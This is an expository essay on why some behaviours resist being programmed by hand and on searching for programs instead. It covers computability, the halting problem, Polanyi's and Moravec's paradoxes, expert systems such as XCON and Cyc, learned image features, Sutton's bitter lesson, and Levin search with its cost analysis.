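# Behaviours we cannot program step by step, and the limits of searching for programs that produce them

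## What it takes to have a program for a behaviour

A computer program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow without understanding them. Usually a programmer writes it by working out how to do the task step by step and putting the steps into a programming language. For many behaviours, this is hard to do. Almost anyone can tell a handwritten 7 from a handwritten 1, but hardly anyone could give rules for it that a machine could follow. Engineers who want such a behaviour have a computer search for a program by generating candidates, testing them and keeping those that pass. Most of today's AI systems were made this way, but the search was over the numerical settings of a neural network instead of lines of code.

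A search for a program can fail because no program produces the behaviour, because no one can specify the behaviour well enough to test for it, or because the program exists but no feasible search will find it. People often confuse these limits and can mistake a result about one for a result about another. We need a few definitions to distinguish them.

### Functions, programs and computability

A function, in the mathematical sense, pairs every input with one output. Addition pairs two numbers with their sum. The question "Does this picture show a 7?" pairs every picture with yes or no. A function specifies the output for each input, but not how to work it out. The behaviour an engineer wants from a machine (the target behaviour) is also a function, which pairs each situation with an action.

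A program is a method for getting answers. In *Paradoxes of Impossibility*, the philosopher of science John Norton sets three conditions on what logicians call an effective method: its finite set of instructions must always give the right answer, must do so after finitely many steps, and must require no insight from whoever carries them out. "Pick a number and check whether it equals the sum of its factors" fails as a method for finding perfect numbers because the reader has to decide which number to pick. A function is computable if some program gives the correct output on every input.

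Whether some program can compute a function does not depend on which general-purpose programming language we use, because all such languages can compute the same functions as a Turing machine. This is an idealised machine that Alan Turing described in 1936. Its head moves along an endless tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a finite table of rules. The Church-Turing thesis, which goes back to Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, holds that a Turing machine can compute every function that a person could compute by following fixed rules with pencil, paper and unlimited time.

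The thesis links an informal idea to an exact one, and Turing thought it could not be proved mathematically. But the case for it is strong. Copeland and Shagrir recount in *The Church-Turing Thesis* that four definitions of computability appeared independently in 1936 and turned out to cover the same functions, and that no one has found a counterexample to the thesis since.

A program's length is the number of bits needed to write it in some fixed language. The choice of language matters little for long programs, because a translator between two languages adds only a fixed number of bits.

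### A program can exist without anyone having it

By definition, something is computable if a program for it exists, even if nobody knows which program it is. Weber (2011) says in *Math 29*, course notes on computability theory, that this aspect of the subject bothers people most.

A standard example uses the decimals of pi. Let f(n) be 1 if a run of n consecutive 7s occurs somewhere in them, and 0 if not. At first sight f looks uncomputable. The digits never end, so no amount of looking could establish that a run is absent. But any run of 7s contains all the shorter ones, which leaves only two possibilities. Either runs of every length occur, and f(n) is always 1, or there is a longest run, of length N say, and f(n) is 1 up to N and 0 beyond it. Now write out a list of programs:

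- output 1 whatever n is;
- output 1 if n is at most 0, otherwise 0;
- output 1 if n is at most 1, otherwise 0;
- output 1 if n is at most 2, otherwise 0; and so on.

Every program on the list is trivial, and exactly one of them computes f. So f is computable, although no one knows which program computes it. Weber pictures this kind of proof as a fleet of programs, each using a different guess for the value.

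Calculating digits of pi can rule out a few of the programs. In *Intuitionists need new examples*, the logician Richard Zach (2005) mentions ten consecutive 7s starting at digit 22,869,046,249, which rule out every threshold below ten. More digits may rule out more thresholds, but no finite stretch can confirm one, because a longer run may always lie further on. Nor can a finite stretch confirm the program that always outputs 1. A proof that pi is normal, meaning that every block of digits occurs as often as it would in a random sequence, would show that this program is the correct one. A 2007 post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, *770 in Pi*, described that question as unresolved, and it still is.

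Some mathematicians, the intuitionists, reject the whole argument. They accept that a thing exists only when someone can construct it, and they do not grant that "either runs of every length occur or there is a longest one" until someone has shown which. Brouwer and Heyting's stock example was whether the sequence 0123456789 occurs in pi. Zach points out that it does, beginning at the 17,387,594,880th digit. Even before this was discovered, a classical mathematician would have said that one of two programs, "print yes" and "print no", gave the right answer.

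The pi function is artificial, but for ordinary tasks too, a program can exist without anyone having it. Norton observes that a program certainly exists for any task with finitely many possible inputs, because one can list every input beside its correct output and have the machine look the answer up. Suppose the inputs are black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, a common size for images of handwritten digits. Each picture has 784 pixels and each pixel has two states, so the table needs 2^784 rows, or about 10^236. The observable universe has only roughly 10^80 atoms, so the table could not be stored, and someone would also have to fill in the answers.

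Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, considered such a table for chess, a "dictionary" listing the right move for every position. He estimated that there were roughly 10^43 positions and dropped the idea.

Computability is a very weak property for finite tasks, because every finite task has it. An engineer needs a program that is short enough to store and fast enough to run, and a way to obtain it.

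### Three obstacles

For some functions there is no program at all. The classic case is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever on a given input. No program can do this in every case. Suppose one could, and call it HALTS. Given program X and input Y, it always outputs 1 if X stops on Y and 0 if X does not. We could then build a second program, NEMESIS, which takes the text of a program X and runs HALTS to find out whether X stops when given its own text as input. If HALTS outputs 1, NEMESIS goes into an endless loop. If HALTS outputs 0, NEMESIS stops. Now suppose NEMESIS is run on its own text. If it stops, HALTS must have output 0, wrongly indicating that NEMESIS does not stop. If it loops, HALTS must have output 1, wrongly indicating that NEMESIS stops. HALTS is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

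This result rules out only a single program that answers correctly for every program and input. For any one program and input, either "print 1" or "print 0" is correct, just as with a single question about pi. Rice's theorem extends the impossibility to every non-trivial question about what a program computes. The proof also needs infinitely many possible inputs, because a lookup table can always handle a finite set of cases. The halting problem does not explain why an engineer cannot get a machine to recognise a 7.

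A program that plays chess perfectly is easy to describe but would take too long to run. From the current position, it lists every legal move, every reply, and so on to the end of every possible game. Every game ends, because the rules make it a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The program then works backwards from the final positions. A position is won for the player to move if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent, and drawn otherwise. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a move by each side gives about 10^3 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives 10^120. He wrote that a machine examining one line of play per microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move, but his own figures give more than 10^106 years.

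Some games do have a quick rule for classifying any position. One is Nim, in which players take matches from piles. The rule is to write the size of each pile in binary, one under another, and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move will lose against correct play. For example, piles of 3, 5 and 6 (011, 101 and 110) have two ones in each column. Chess also has an exact classification of this kind, but no one knows a quick way to compute it, and Shannon doubted that a simple one would ever be found.

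Recognising a handwritten 7 is hard for a different reason. A program for it exists, if only as a lookup table, and the ease with which people do it suggests that a far smaller one exists too, but no one can state it. Faster computers would help with chess but not with the halting problem, and they would help with recognising a 7 only if someone already knew what to run on them.

### What unlimited computing power would settle

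That last point has grown into an argument about what it means to understand a problem. *Unbounded analysis*, an essay for AI alignment researchers, argues that someone who cannot state a program for a task, even assuming unlimited computing power, is confused about what kind of work the task requires. An unlimited computer can do everything a real one can, so buying hardware will not clear up the confusion.

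The history of computer chess is the essay's main evidence. In the 1830s, American audiences paid to see the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton with a human player hidden inside. In *Maelzel's Chess-Player*, published in April 1836, the writer Edgar Allan Poe argued correctly that the machine was a fraud. He also argued that it had to be one. He reasoned that wheels and gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the one before. But in chess, he argued, no move follows necessarily from the position, and the opponent's will intervenes at every turn, so the play must be "regulated by mind, and by nothing else". Shannon pointed out another weak step. Poe assumed that a machine that always wins is as easy to build as one that sometimes wins, so he took the Turk's occasional defeats as proof of a human operator.

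Poe had noticed the branching of possibilities that makes chess take so much computation, but he lacked the idea that a machine can go through the branches one after another, each by fixed steps. Shannon had that idea and could write down a perfect player in a paragraph, at a time when no computer could play even a passable game. *Unbounded analysis* credits the difference mostly to the work Church and Turing did between Poe's time and Shannon's. It adds that Deep Blue's code would have been little use to Poe without Shannon's outline.

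The essay draws a practical check from this: "Can I write code yet?" Suppose a theorist defines the best chess move as the one with the greatest "ideal goodness", gives goodness a Greek letter and proves theorems about it. A programmer building the player could write the code that draws the board and accepts moves, but wouldn't know what to write in the module that computes goodness. The essay says AI alignment is at this stage, because no one knows how to write a program that would be a "nice AI", even on an impossibly large computer.

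The argument establishes less than it may seem to. Passing the check does not provide a practical method. Deep Blue's defeat of the world champion Garry Kasparov came 47 years and several new ideas after Shannon's paper. One of those ideas was alpha-beta pruning, a way to skip branches that cannot affect the choice of move. A task that fails the check may still be possible, and Poe was mistaken to conclude otherwise.

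Sometimes people also can't write a program for a behaviour even though they aren't confused about it. The halting problem is one example, and the proof above explains why no program exists. The pi function is another, at least if "unlimited" still means finitely many steps, because people only lack a fact about pi. The inference from not having a program to being confused works best for tasks that people or animals already perform, because there is good reason to think that programs of reasonable size exist for them.

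Studying the unlimited case does not automatically remove the confusion either. The essay warns against solutions that simplify the hard part away or put it into an extra term that no one can calculate. In both cases, a warning sign is that the paper was too easy to write.

### Procedure, test, recognition

The check has two outcomes, but people's grasp of a behaviour comes in at least three grades.

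In the best case, someone can write the procedure as explicit steps that a machine can follow. This is possible for Nim and for perfect chess, though the chess program would take far too long to run.

Often no one can write a procedure for a behaviour, but someone can write a test that scores candidates mechanically. A few lines of code can determine who has won a game of chess without specifying how to win. Similarly, a proof checker can confirm each step of a proof without having a method for finding one.

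Sometimes people can only recognise good results when they see them. They laugh at a joke or prefer one translation to another, and they often agree with each other, but they cannot turn these judgements into steps for a machine. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge.

These grades describe what people know at a given time, so a behaviour can move between them. They matter for the unlimited-computing argument because someone with a good test and unlimited computing power can run through all programs and keep one that passes. Levin search, the classic method of this kind, shares out running time so that programs that never stop cannot block the rest. Unlimited computing power does not help someone with neither a procedure nor a test, because they have no way to tell which program to keep.

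### Searching for the program instead of writing it

Ajeya Cotra, in *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*, uses tic-tac-toe to explain the move from writing programs to searching for them. Someone who writes the program directly has to know how to play, because they must spell out rules such as “start in the corner” and “if the other player went first and left the centre free, take the centre”. Someone who plays badly can instead describe the form that any tic-tac-toe program must have, which is that it takes in the moves so far and puts out a legal next move. A computer can then fill in the rest in many different ways, play the resulting programs against each other and keep the one that wins most often.

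Any such search has a space of candidates, a test, and a rule for choosing the next candidate. Here the candidates are all possible strategies, and the test is to play games and score 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In the simplest version, exhaustive search, the rule is to try every candidate.

Cotra calls listing the candidates straightforward but time-consuming, which understates how long it would take. In tic-tac-toe, a complete plan for the first player fixes one of 9 opening moves, one of 7 moves after each of the 8 possible replies, one of 5 in each of the 48 situations that can follow, and one of 3 in each of the 192 after that. Even for a game this simple, there are about 10^133 such plans, ignoring that some games end early.

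The game has at most 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 sequences of moves. In moments, a computer can work backwards through all of them, as Shannon proposed for chess. Shannon's program searches among moves, and he had to know how to write it. Searching for a program means going through whole strategies instead, which nobody has to know how to write, but there are enormously more of them to search.

The success of a search depends mostly on its rule for choosing the next candidate. Cotra's improvement on trying every strategy is local search, which starts from a random strategy, changes a handful of its moves, keeps the change if the new version beats the old, and repeats. This search is guided because the scores so far influence what it tries next.

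The blanks can also be numbers instead of moves. Shannon's practical chess program scored a position by adding up material, with 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, and subtracting half a point for each weak pawn. Shannon admitted that the half point was his own rough estimate. If the numbers are left blank, the formula becomes a template, and each way of filling it in is a candidate program. A neural network is also a template, but with far more blanks, up to hundreds of billions in the systems that Cotra described in 2021.

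### Most functions have no short program

A search can find only the programs in its search space, however clever its rule. The spaces we can search contain fairly short programs, so it matters how many functions have one.

Very few functions have a program much shorter than a table of their answers, and we can prove this by counting. Programs are strings of bits, and there are fewer than 2^k strings shorter than k bits. Take the functions that give a yes or no for every string of 10 bits. There are 1,024 such strings and two possible answers for each, so there are 2^1024 functions, and a table of answers for any one of them takes 1,024 bits. There are fewer than 2^1000 programs shorter than 1,000 bits, and each computes at most one function. So fewer than one function in 2^24, about 17 million, has a program that short. The rest need at least 1,000 bits, at most 24 fewer than the table.

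By the same calculation, fewer than one in five hundred of the ways to sort the 28 by 28 pictures into two classes have a program at least ten bits shorter than the full list of 2^784 answers.

When the inputs are all the whole numbers, some functions have no program that computes them. Norton explains that all programs can be put in a numbered list, and one can then define a function whose output differs from the first program's on input 1, from the second's on input 2, and so on, so no program in the list computes it. Uncomputable functions vastly outnumber computable ones.

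Program search would be pointless for functions picked at random, but the functions engineers want have regularities. For example, a picture of a 7 usually still shows a 7 after one pixel changes, a regularity that a random sorting of pictures would lack. A human brain also sorts such pictures with a finite amount of tissue, which is good evidence, though not proof, that a program of manageable length exists.

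Whether a search would find that program is a separate matter. Cotra cites a theorem that a large enough neural network, with the right settings, can represent virtually any mapping from one list of numbers to another. This is much the same guarantee as the lookup table gives. The network for a given task might still have to be absurdly large, or a network of modest size might exist but with settings that the search is astronomically unlikely to find.

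## Why some skills resist being written as rules

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that most human skill was like recognising a 7. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he wrote that there are things we "know but cannot tell". A cyclist may have no idea how they keep their balance, or the wrong idea, and still ride well. Similarly, we can pick out a friend at a glance, though any description we can give of them fits millions of strangers. The British police had a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the likeness was only one clue among others.

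Polanyi also cited an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon came to expect a shock when one of those syllables appeared, but they named the wrong syllables when asked, so they could tell them apart without knowing what they were going by.

Polanyi's explanation was that a skilled person relies on the details without attending to them. A batsman has to watch the ball, and if he looks at his bat he spoils the stroke. Polanyi concluded that nobody can rely on a detail and study it at the same time. If he was right, people won't discover the rules of a skill by concentrating harder while they use it, though someone watching them might.

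### Which jobs computers took over

In 2014 the economist David Autor named this Polanyi's paradox and used it to explain which jobs had gone to computers. Before machine learning, a computer could usually take over a task only after somebody had written down the steps. So computers took over "routine" tasks such as bookkeeping, filing and repetitive assembly, many of them in middle-paid jobs. People kept professional work that calls for judgement or persuasion, and manual work such as cleaning, which calls for good eyesight and constant small adjustments. Employment grew at both ends of the pay scale and shrank in the middle.

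The paradox predicts which tasks a computer can do, but not what happens to the people who used to do them. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks, who both did a lot of routine work forty years ago. Since then, accounting clerks' wages have risen by 39% and their employment has fallen by 32%, while inventory clerks' wages have fallen by 13% and their employment has risen by 175%. In both jobs, computers took over the tasks that someone could write down as rules. Software took over the accounting clerks' easier tasks, filing and basic arithmetic, and left them the difficult reconciliations. Scanners and inventory systems took over the inventory clerks' more skilled tasks, tracking and pricing, and left them the counting and stocking.

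In the March 2026 lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Autor (2026) still uses the difference between explicit and tacit knowledge to distinguish AI from traditional computing. The slides trace the rule-following computer back to the Jacquard loom of 1801.

### Moravec's observation

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers play checkers like an adult, and "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. People often quote this alongside Polanyi, who was talking about what people can put into words, whereas Moravec was talking about what engineers can build. Chess masters can't fully explain how they spot a good move, but this mattered little for building chess programs, because Shannon's method of searching through moves doesn't depend on how they do it.

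Moravec's explanation was evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to build excellent machinery for it, most of it unconscious. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec thought it seemed hard only because we are bad at it. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, thinks age alone can't explain the pattern, because basic communication is old too and computers exchange information far faster than we do. He adds that doing the task better must also have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction. He suggests the pattern surprises people because we judge how hard a task is by how much people differ at it. Nearly everyone walks about equally well, so walking looks easy, whereas a few people are vastly better than the rest of us at mathematics.

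The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the pattern exists. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an early 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology, he points out that nobody has tested it. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, which AI researchers don't work on. They ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring how bright a picture is, and mostly avoid tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so human and machine difficulty will look opposed among them, whether or not that is true of tasks in general.

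That is a good reason not to use Moravec's observation as a law for forecasting, but the history it describes did happen. Erdil notes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not outline the cats in a photograph as well as a person until the 2010s. We still need to explain why nobody in 1960 wrote a program to outline cats.

### Three explanations

Polanyi's paradox is that people can perform some tasks without being able to state the procedure, and there are several possible reasons for this. They may be unable to inspect how they do the task. The shortest correct program may be long, so no compact rule exists. Or the behaviour may be vague, with no settled answer in borderline cases. Discussions of tacit knowledge often fail to distinguish these reasons, although each calls for a different remedy.

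If the only problem is inspection, meaning that performers can't observe the rule they follow, then a rule of reasonable size exists and an outsider should be able to find it by studying the performer. We would expect people to be wrong about their own cues, as they were in the shock experiment, and researchers to find by measurement the cues that do predict their behaviour. Polanyi accepted that "motion studies", which break a skill down into movements, can recover some of what the performer can't say. He thought they were always incomplete, because a learner who has practised the separate movements must still discover the knack of putting them together.

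For cycling, the outsider's approach works rather well. In his 1958 book *Personal Knowledge*, Polanyi gave the rule himself. A cyclist who starts to fall steers towards the fall, and for a given lean the curve has to be gentler the faster they are going. The physics fits on one line. A bicycle leaning at angle θ and moving at speed v is in balance on a circle of radius r when

tan θ = v² / (g r),

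where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. With a lean of 5 degrees and a speed of 4 metres per second, the radius comes to about 19 metres. At double the speed it is about 75 metres. A machine that rides a bicycle also has to sense its lean and correct its steering in time, so the formula isn't the whole program. But most of what the cyclist couldn't tell us turns out to be short.

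A skill can also be hard to write as rules because it has too many parts, even if each part is easy to state. In *Creating Software with Machine Learning*, Norvig (2017) describes wanting a program to decide whether "bank" in a sentence means a riverbank or a money bank. He told his audience he was giving up, because he reckoned he would have to write down definitions, English grammar and a great many facts about the world to handle one word in one language.

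One method for telling apart two meanings of "bank" uses no grammar. It starts with a bag of words for each meaning, filled from the dictionary definitions. For each new sentence containing "bank", it calculates which bag would be more likely to produce the sentence's words in a random draw. "Loans" is in the money bag, so a sentence about loans probably belongs there. The method then adds all the sentence's words to that bag and goes on to the next sentence. Four versions of this method got 80 to 85% of cases right with a million words of text, and around 95% with a billion. The amount of text made much more difference than the choice of version.

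The finished program is basically two long lists of words with counts. It is easy to understand, and any English speaker would agree that "loans" goes with money, but it is too long to write by hand. If a skill is like this, we'd expect handwritten rules to keep needing more exceptions, and attempts to shrink a working program to fail below a certain size. Studying experts more closely won't help much, because somebody would still have to write everything down. The remedy is to get most of the program from data.

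Vagueness is a different problem, because a vague target behaviour isn't completely defined. There is no fact about exactly how many centimetres make a man tall, or whether some borderline remark is rude. The evidence for vagueness would be that careful judges disagree about the same cases and still disagree when given more time and information. Disagreement or hesitation alone isn't enough, because people can also disagree or hesitate when there is a right answer but they lack the information to find it. Polanyi mentions that the spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of Gold, his suspected accomplice, and recognised him only in a film of him walking about.

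No program can find a boundary that doesn't exist, and if people label the examples inconsistently, a program trained on them will at best reproduce the inconsistency. People can choose where to draw the line, as the law does with a voting age, or ask for a graded answer instead of a yes or no. Norvig's photo software gave graded answers. When he searched for "nose", it showed him a few very prominent noses, although he had many other pictures with noses.

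### How long is a program for recognising a 7?

Someone writing rules for recognising a handwritten 7 might begin with "a horizontal stroke at the top, joined at its right end to a stroke that runs down to the left". The rules must also allow for the bar that many people put through the middle and the small hook that some draw at the left end of the top stroke. Some people write a 1 with a flag so long that it fits the definition of a 7, and a hurried 9 whose loop hasn't closed may fit it too. The machine has only pixels, so "stroke", "horizontal" and "joined" each need a definition that still works despite smudges, gaps and slanted handwriting.

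In 1998 Yann LeCun and colleagues described LeNet-5, a neural network that reads handwritten digits and misread about 1% of its test images. It has about 60,000 parameters, which are the numbers set during training. Rounding such numbers to 8 bits each usually reduces accuracy very little, and 60,000 × 8 is 480,000 bits. The code that multiplies and adds them can be very short. So a program of under 500,000 bits is enough for this level of accuracy, whereas the lookup table needs 2^784 rows.

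This gives an upper bound on the length of the shortest program, but no lower bound. There may be a compact rule for recognising digits that nobody has thought of. Proving otherwise would require ruling out every shorter program, and the counting argument doesn't do that because it applies to functions collectively, not to a particular task such as recognising handwritten digits. The length of the shortest program also depends on how many mistakes we will accept. LeCun and colleagues also tried a much simpler template, which gives each pixel a weight for each digit and adds up the weights. It needs only 7,850 numbers, or about 63,000 bits, but it got 12% of the test images wrong.

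Nobody has written LeNet-5 by hand, mainly because nobody knows which 60,000 numbers to write. A programmer can work out a long payroll program piece by piece because each piece has a job they understand, but the network's numbers don't divide up that way. Half a million bits is about 60,000 characters, or roughly 10,000 words of English, and programmers often write much longer programs, so length can't be the main reason. Vagueness explains very little here, since most digits are clear and the writer of an unclear one usually knew which digit they meant.

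Brains can recognise digits too, but biology doesn't supply the missing floor. Erdil puts the brain at about 100 trillion connections between nerve cells, which would take up 100 terabytes at 8 bits each. That storage covers everything a person knows and does, so we can learn little from it about recognising digits. He puts the human genome at only around 400 megabytes. (Three billion base pairs at two bits each would come to about 750, but the argument doesn't depend on this.) The genome is far too small to list the strengths of the connections. It can only describe how to build a brain that learns, and experience has to supply the rest. Instructions for acquiring a skill can therefore be far shorter than a description of the acquired skill. LeNet-5's training program is similarly short, and most of the information in its parameters comes from the example digits.

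### When people wrote the rules anyway

From the 1970s on, many researchers tried to put human expertise into computers by building expert systems, which are programs made up largely of if-then rules. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed an expert, wrote rules, ran them on real cases and went back to the expert with the mistakes. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the founders of the field, called this process the field's bottleneck.

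R1, later known as XCON, was the great commercial success among expert systems. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote it for the Digital Equipment Corporation, which sold computers assembled from hundreds of separate parts. XCON checked that a customer's order was complete and worked out how the parts fitted together, and the company credited it with saving tens of millions of dollars a year. It had about 750 rules when it went into use in 1980 and about 3,300 by 1984. In 1987, Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported that it had 6,200 rules, that about half of them changed every year, and that changing them was becoming harder.

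Some of this growth happened because Digital kept bringing out new products, so the rising count doesn't show that configuring one fixed range of computers takes thousands of rules. The yearly upheaval is perhaps more informative than the count. Unlike people recognising a face, engineers configuring a computer can say why a cable goes where it does, and much of the knowledge was already in manuals. The rule base was still long and awkward to maintain, and better introspection would not have fixed that.

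Douglas Lenat started a far more ambitious attempt, Cyc, in 1984. He aimed to write down common sense, such as that people stay dead or that a glass of water should be carried upright. He hoped that once Cyc had enough common sense, it could read and learn the rest by itself. In 1986 he estimated that the job would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. Yuxi Liu's history of the project, *Cyc* (2025), puts the actual total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars. Cyc found some commercial uses, but it never became able to learn the rest by itself, and Liu judges the project a failure.

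Cyc doesn't prove that common sense has no short program. It was a single project, most of it closed to outsiders, and it could have failed because its logical language was a poor choice or because drawing conclusions from millions of assertions was too slow. The overrun in size does suggest that Lenat badly underestimated how long such a program would have to be. Vagueness and context also caused trouble. For example, vampires don't exist, but Dracula is a vampire, so Cyc's builders divided its knowledge into thousands of contexts in which different things could be true. Lenat never accepted that the approach was mistaken. In a 2023 paper with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, he argued that language models need something like Cyc, because a system with explicit knowledge can show each step of its reasoning.

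### The 2012 ImageNet result

In computer vision, people mostly wrote features instead of whole rules. A feature is a measurement of the image that its designer expects to be useful, such as the directions of the edges in a small patch. A program computed these measurements, and a learning algorithm then worked out how much weight to give each one. The designer's ideas limited what it could learn. Autor and Thompson describe the same limit in medicine: a diagnostic system that weighs ten variables will never discover that an eleventh matters. (A neural network won't discover it either if nobody records the eleventh variable. Photographs do contain the information, and hand-designed features throw much of it away.)

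ImageNet was a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. A program could name five categories for each photograph, and it made an error if none of them was right. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network, now known as AlexNet, that learned its own features from the pixels. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry, which combined several classifiers built on hand-designed features. Both entries learned from the labelled photographs, so the comparison is between learned and designed features. A program made entirely of handwritten rules would presumably have done worse, though these results don't show that directly.

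AlexNet also shows that a parameter count can greatly overstate how long a program a task needs. It had about 60 million parameters and took up some 240 megabytes. In 2016 Forrest Iandola and colleagues matched its accuracy with SqueezeNet, a network they compressed to less than half a megabyte. The task was the same, so 240 megabytes had been an overestimate by a factor of at least 500.

In the 2015 contest the best error rate was below 4%, compared with about 5% for a person who had practised the task, and by 2026 a general-purpose AI model can describe a photograph and discuss what is in it. Norvig's "bank" problem is largely no longer a separate task, because language models work out the meanings of words as part of processing a sentence. Machines have improved less at movement, Moravec's other example. Narayanan still lists football among the things that people find easy and machines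 find hard, but he warns against assuming that robotics must progress slowly. Few people expected the jump in vision either, and most of the ideas behind it dated from the 1980s. Programmers still write rules by hand for tasks that consist of rules, as they do for tax software, because the tax code is already a set of written instructions.

### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by reward), drew a general lesson from such cases in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He wrote that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then levels off, and a general method that uses more computing power eventually overtakes these programs. He names two such methods, search and learning. In chess, deep search beat programs built around human knowledge of the game.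 In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. He describes much the same pattern in Go and computer vision.

The strongest reply to Sutton is that people still supply knowledge, but through the network's design and its training instead of written rules. The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered him within days and pointed to the kind of network used in both LeNet-5 and AlexNet. Its designers knew that an object is the same object wherever it appears in a picture, so they made the network apply the same small set of weights at every position. Because of this sharing, LeNet-5 needs only 60,000 separate numbers for its roughly 340,000 connections. People also choose the training data and decide what counts as an error. For ImageNet, they labelled over a million pictures by hand. Someone who can't state the rule for recognising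 a dog can still label a thousand pictures of dogs, and the program can learn from those labels.

Sutton could accept much of this, since he recommends building in methods that can find structure instead of the structure people have already found. The disagreement is then over how much of the design will last. Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues provided some evidence in 2020 with the Vision Transformer, which has much less built-in knowledge about images than the older kind of network. It did somewhat worse than the older kind when trained only on ImageNet's 1.2 million or so pictures, but as well or better when first trained on up to 300 million. The designers' knowledge helped when examples were scarce, but more data could replace it. This supports Sutton about architectures, but it is much weaker evidence about tests, because someone still has to decide which mistakes matter, however many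 pictures there are.

Autor now thinks that machine learning has changed the problem he named. He and Thompson write that AI has "arguably overcome Polanyi's paradox", since a machine can learn from examples what no programmer could spell out. They add that the machine usually can't pass this knowledge on to us, which Autor calls Polanyi's revenge. Fluent explanations from a system don't necessarily solve this, and researchers have found a language model giving a mistaken account of how it does arithmetic. We can at least examine a network's numbers directly, which Polanyi couldn't do with a cyclist's brain.

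## Trying every program in order of length

Someone who can't write a program for a behaviour, but can write a test for it, could have a machine try every program. Programs are strings of bits, so they are easy to list in order of length, starting with the strings of one bit, then two bits, and so on. The machine runs the first program, tests its output, and goes on to the next if the output fails. Any program that would pass is on the list, so it seems the machine must eventually reach one.

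The machine may never reach the right program. Sooner or later it comes to a program that runs for ever, and it never runs the ones after it. Removing all such programs beforehand would require solving the halting problem, which no program can do. Stopping every program after, say, a million steps would let the machine continue down the list, but the right program may need two million.

### Levin search

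The mathematician Leonid Levin published a way round this in 1973. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, illustrates the idea with two methods for solving a problem, where we don't know which is faster. A machine that alternates between them and stops when either has the answer takes at most twice as long as the faster method would alone. This also works for infinitely many programs, as long as their shares of the machine's time shrink quickly enough. Levin search gives a program of l bits a share of 2^−l, so every extra bit halves the share.

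In phase i of the search, the machine runs every program of up to i bits from the beginning, allowing 2^(i−l) steps for a program of l bits. In phase 10, for example, a 4-bit program gets 64 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. If a program stops within its limit and its output passes the test, the search ends. Otherwise, the machine moves on to the next program once the current one stops or uses up its steps, so a program that never stops can't hold up the search. After the last program, the machine starts phase i + 1, in which each of these programs gets twice as many steps.

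The output can be anything the test accepts. It might be a single answer, such as the factors of a large number. If the aim is a behaviour, the output might be the settings of a neural network or the text of another program.

Running all 2^l strings of l bits for 2^(i−l) steps each would take 2^i steps for each length. To reduce the total, Levin search uses a language in which no program is the beginning of another. If 01 is a program, for example, no other program can start with 01, which rules out a quarter of all longer strings. With this restriction, the shares 2^−l add up to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality), so phase i takes at most 2^i steps in total.

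Now suppose that some program of length l produces a solution in t steps, including the time to check it. It succeeds, at the latest, in the first phase where 2^(i−l) is at least t, which means that 2^i is at least 2^l × t. The phase before was too short, so 2^i is also less than 2 × 2^l × t. All the phases together take at most 2 + 4 + … + 2^i steps, which is less than 2 × 2^i. So

total steps < 4 × 2^l × t.

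Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives a similar derivation with 2 instead of 4, because he assumes the program uses exactly its allowance. This difference hardly matters next to 2^l.

The search order depends on a program's running time as well as its length. An extra bit doubles the search time, and so does doubling t. A 20-bit program that needs 2^30 steps and a 40-bit program that needs 2^10 steps both succeed in phase 50. Levin (2022) points out in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* that a shorter proof of a theorem may therefore be harder to find than a longer one.

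### Why it is called optimal

Suppose an unknown 200-bit program can colour the points of any network with three colours so that no two linked points match, and takes n² steps for a network of n points. Levin search would then need fewer than 4 × 2^200 × n² steps. The factor 4 × 2^200 is enormous, but it is the same for a network of ten points and a network of ten billion. Computer scientists usually compare methods by how their running time grows with the size of the problem, and they call Levin search optimal because its running time grows no faster than that of the best program.

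Levin recalls that Andrey Kolmogorov, one of the century's leading mathematicians, thought this kind of optimality too abstract and urged him to publish a different result from the same work. Levin put both results in a paper he submitted in 1972, after friends warned him that trouble with the Soviet authorities might soon stop him from publishing.

Kolmogorov had a point. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber remarks in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* that the last runner to finish an Olympic 100 metres is also only a constant factor slower than the winner. The search takes 2^l steps for each step of t, and the table shows how long those 2^l steps would take on a computer that carries out 10^18 steps a second.

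| Length of the program | Search time for each step of t |
|---|---|
| 40 bits | about a millionth of a second |
| 60 bits | about 1 second |
| 80 bits | about 14 days |
| 100 bits | about 40,000 years |
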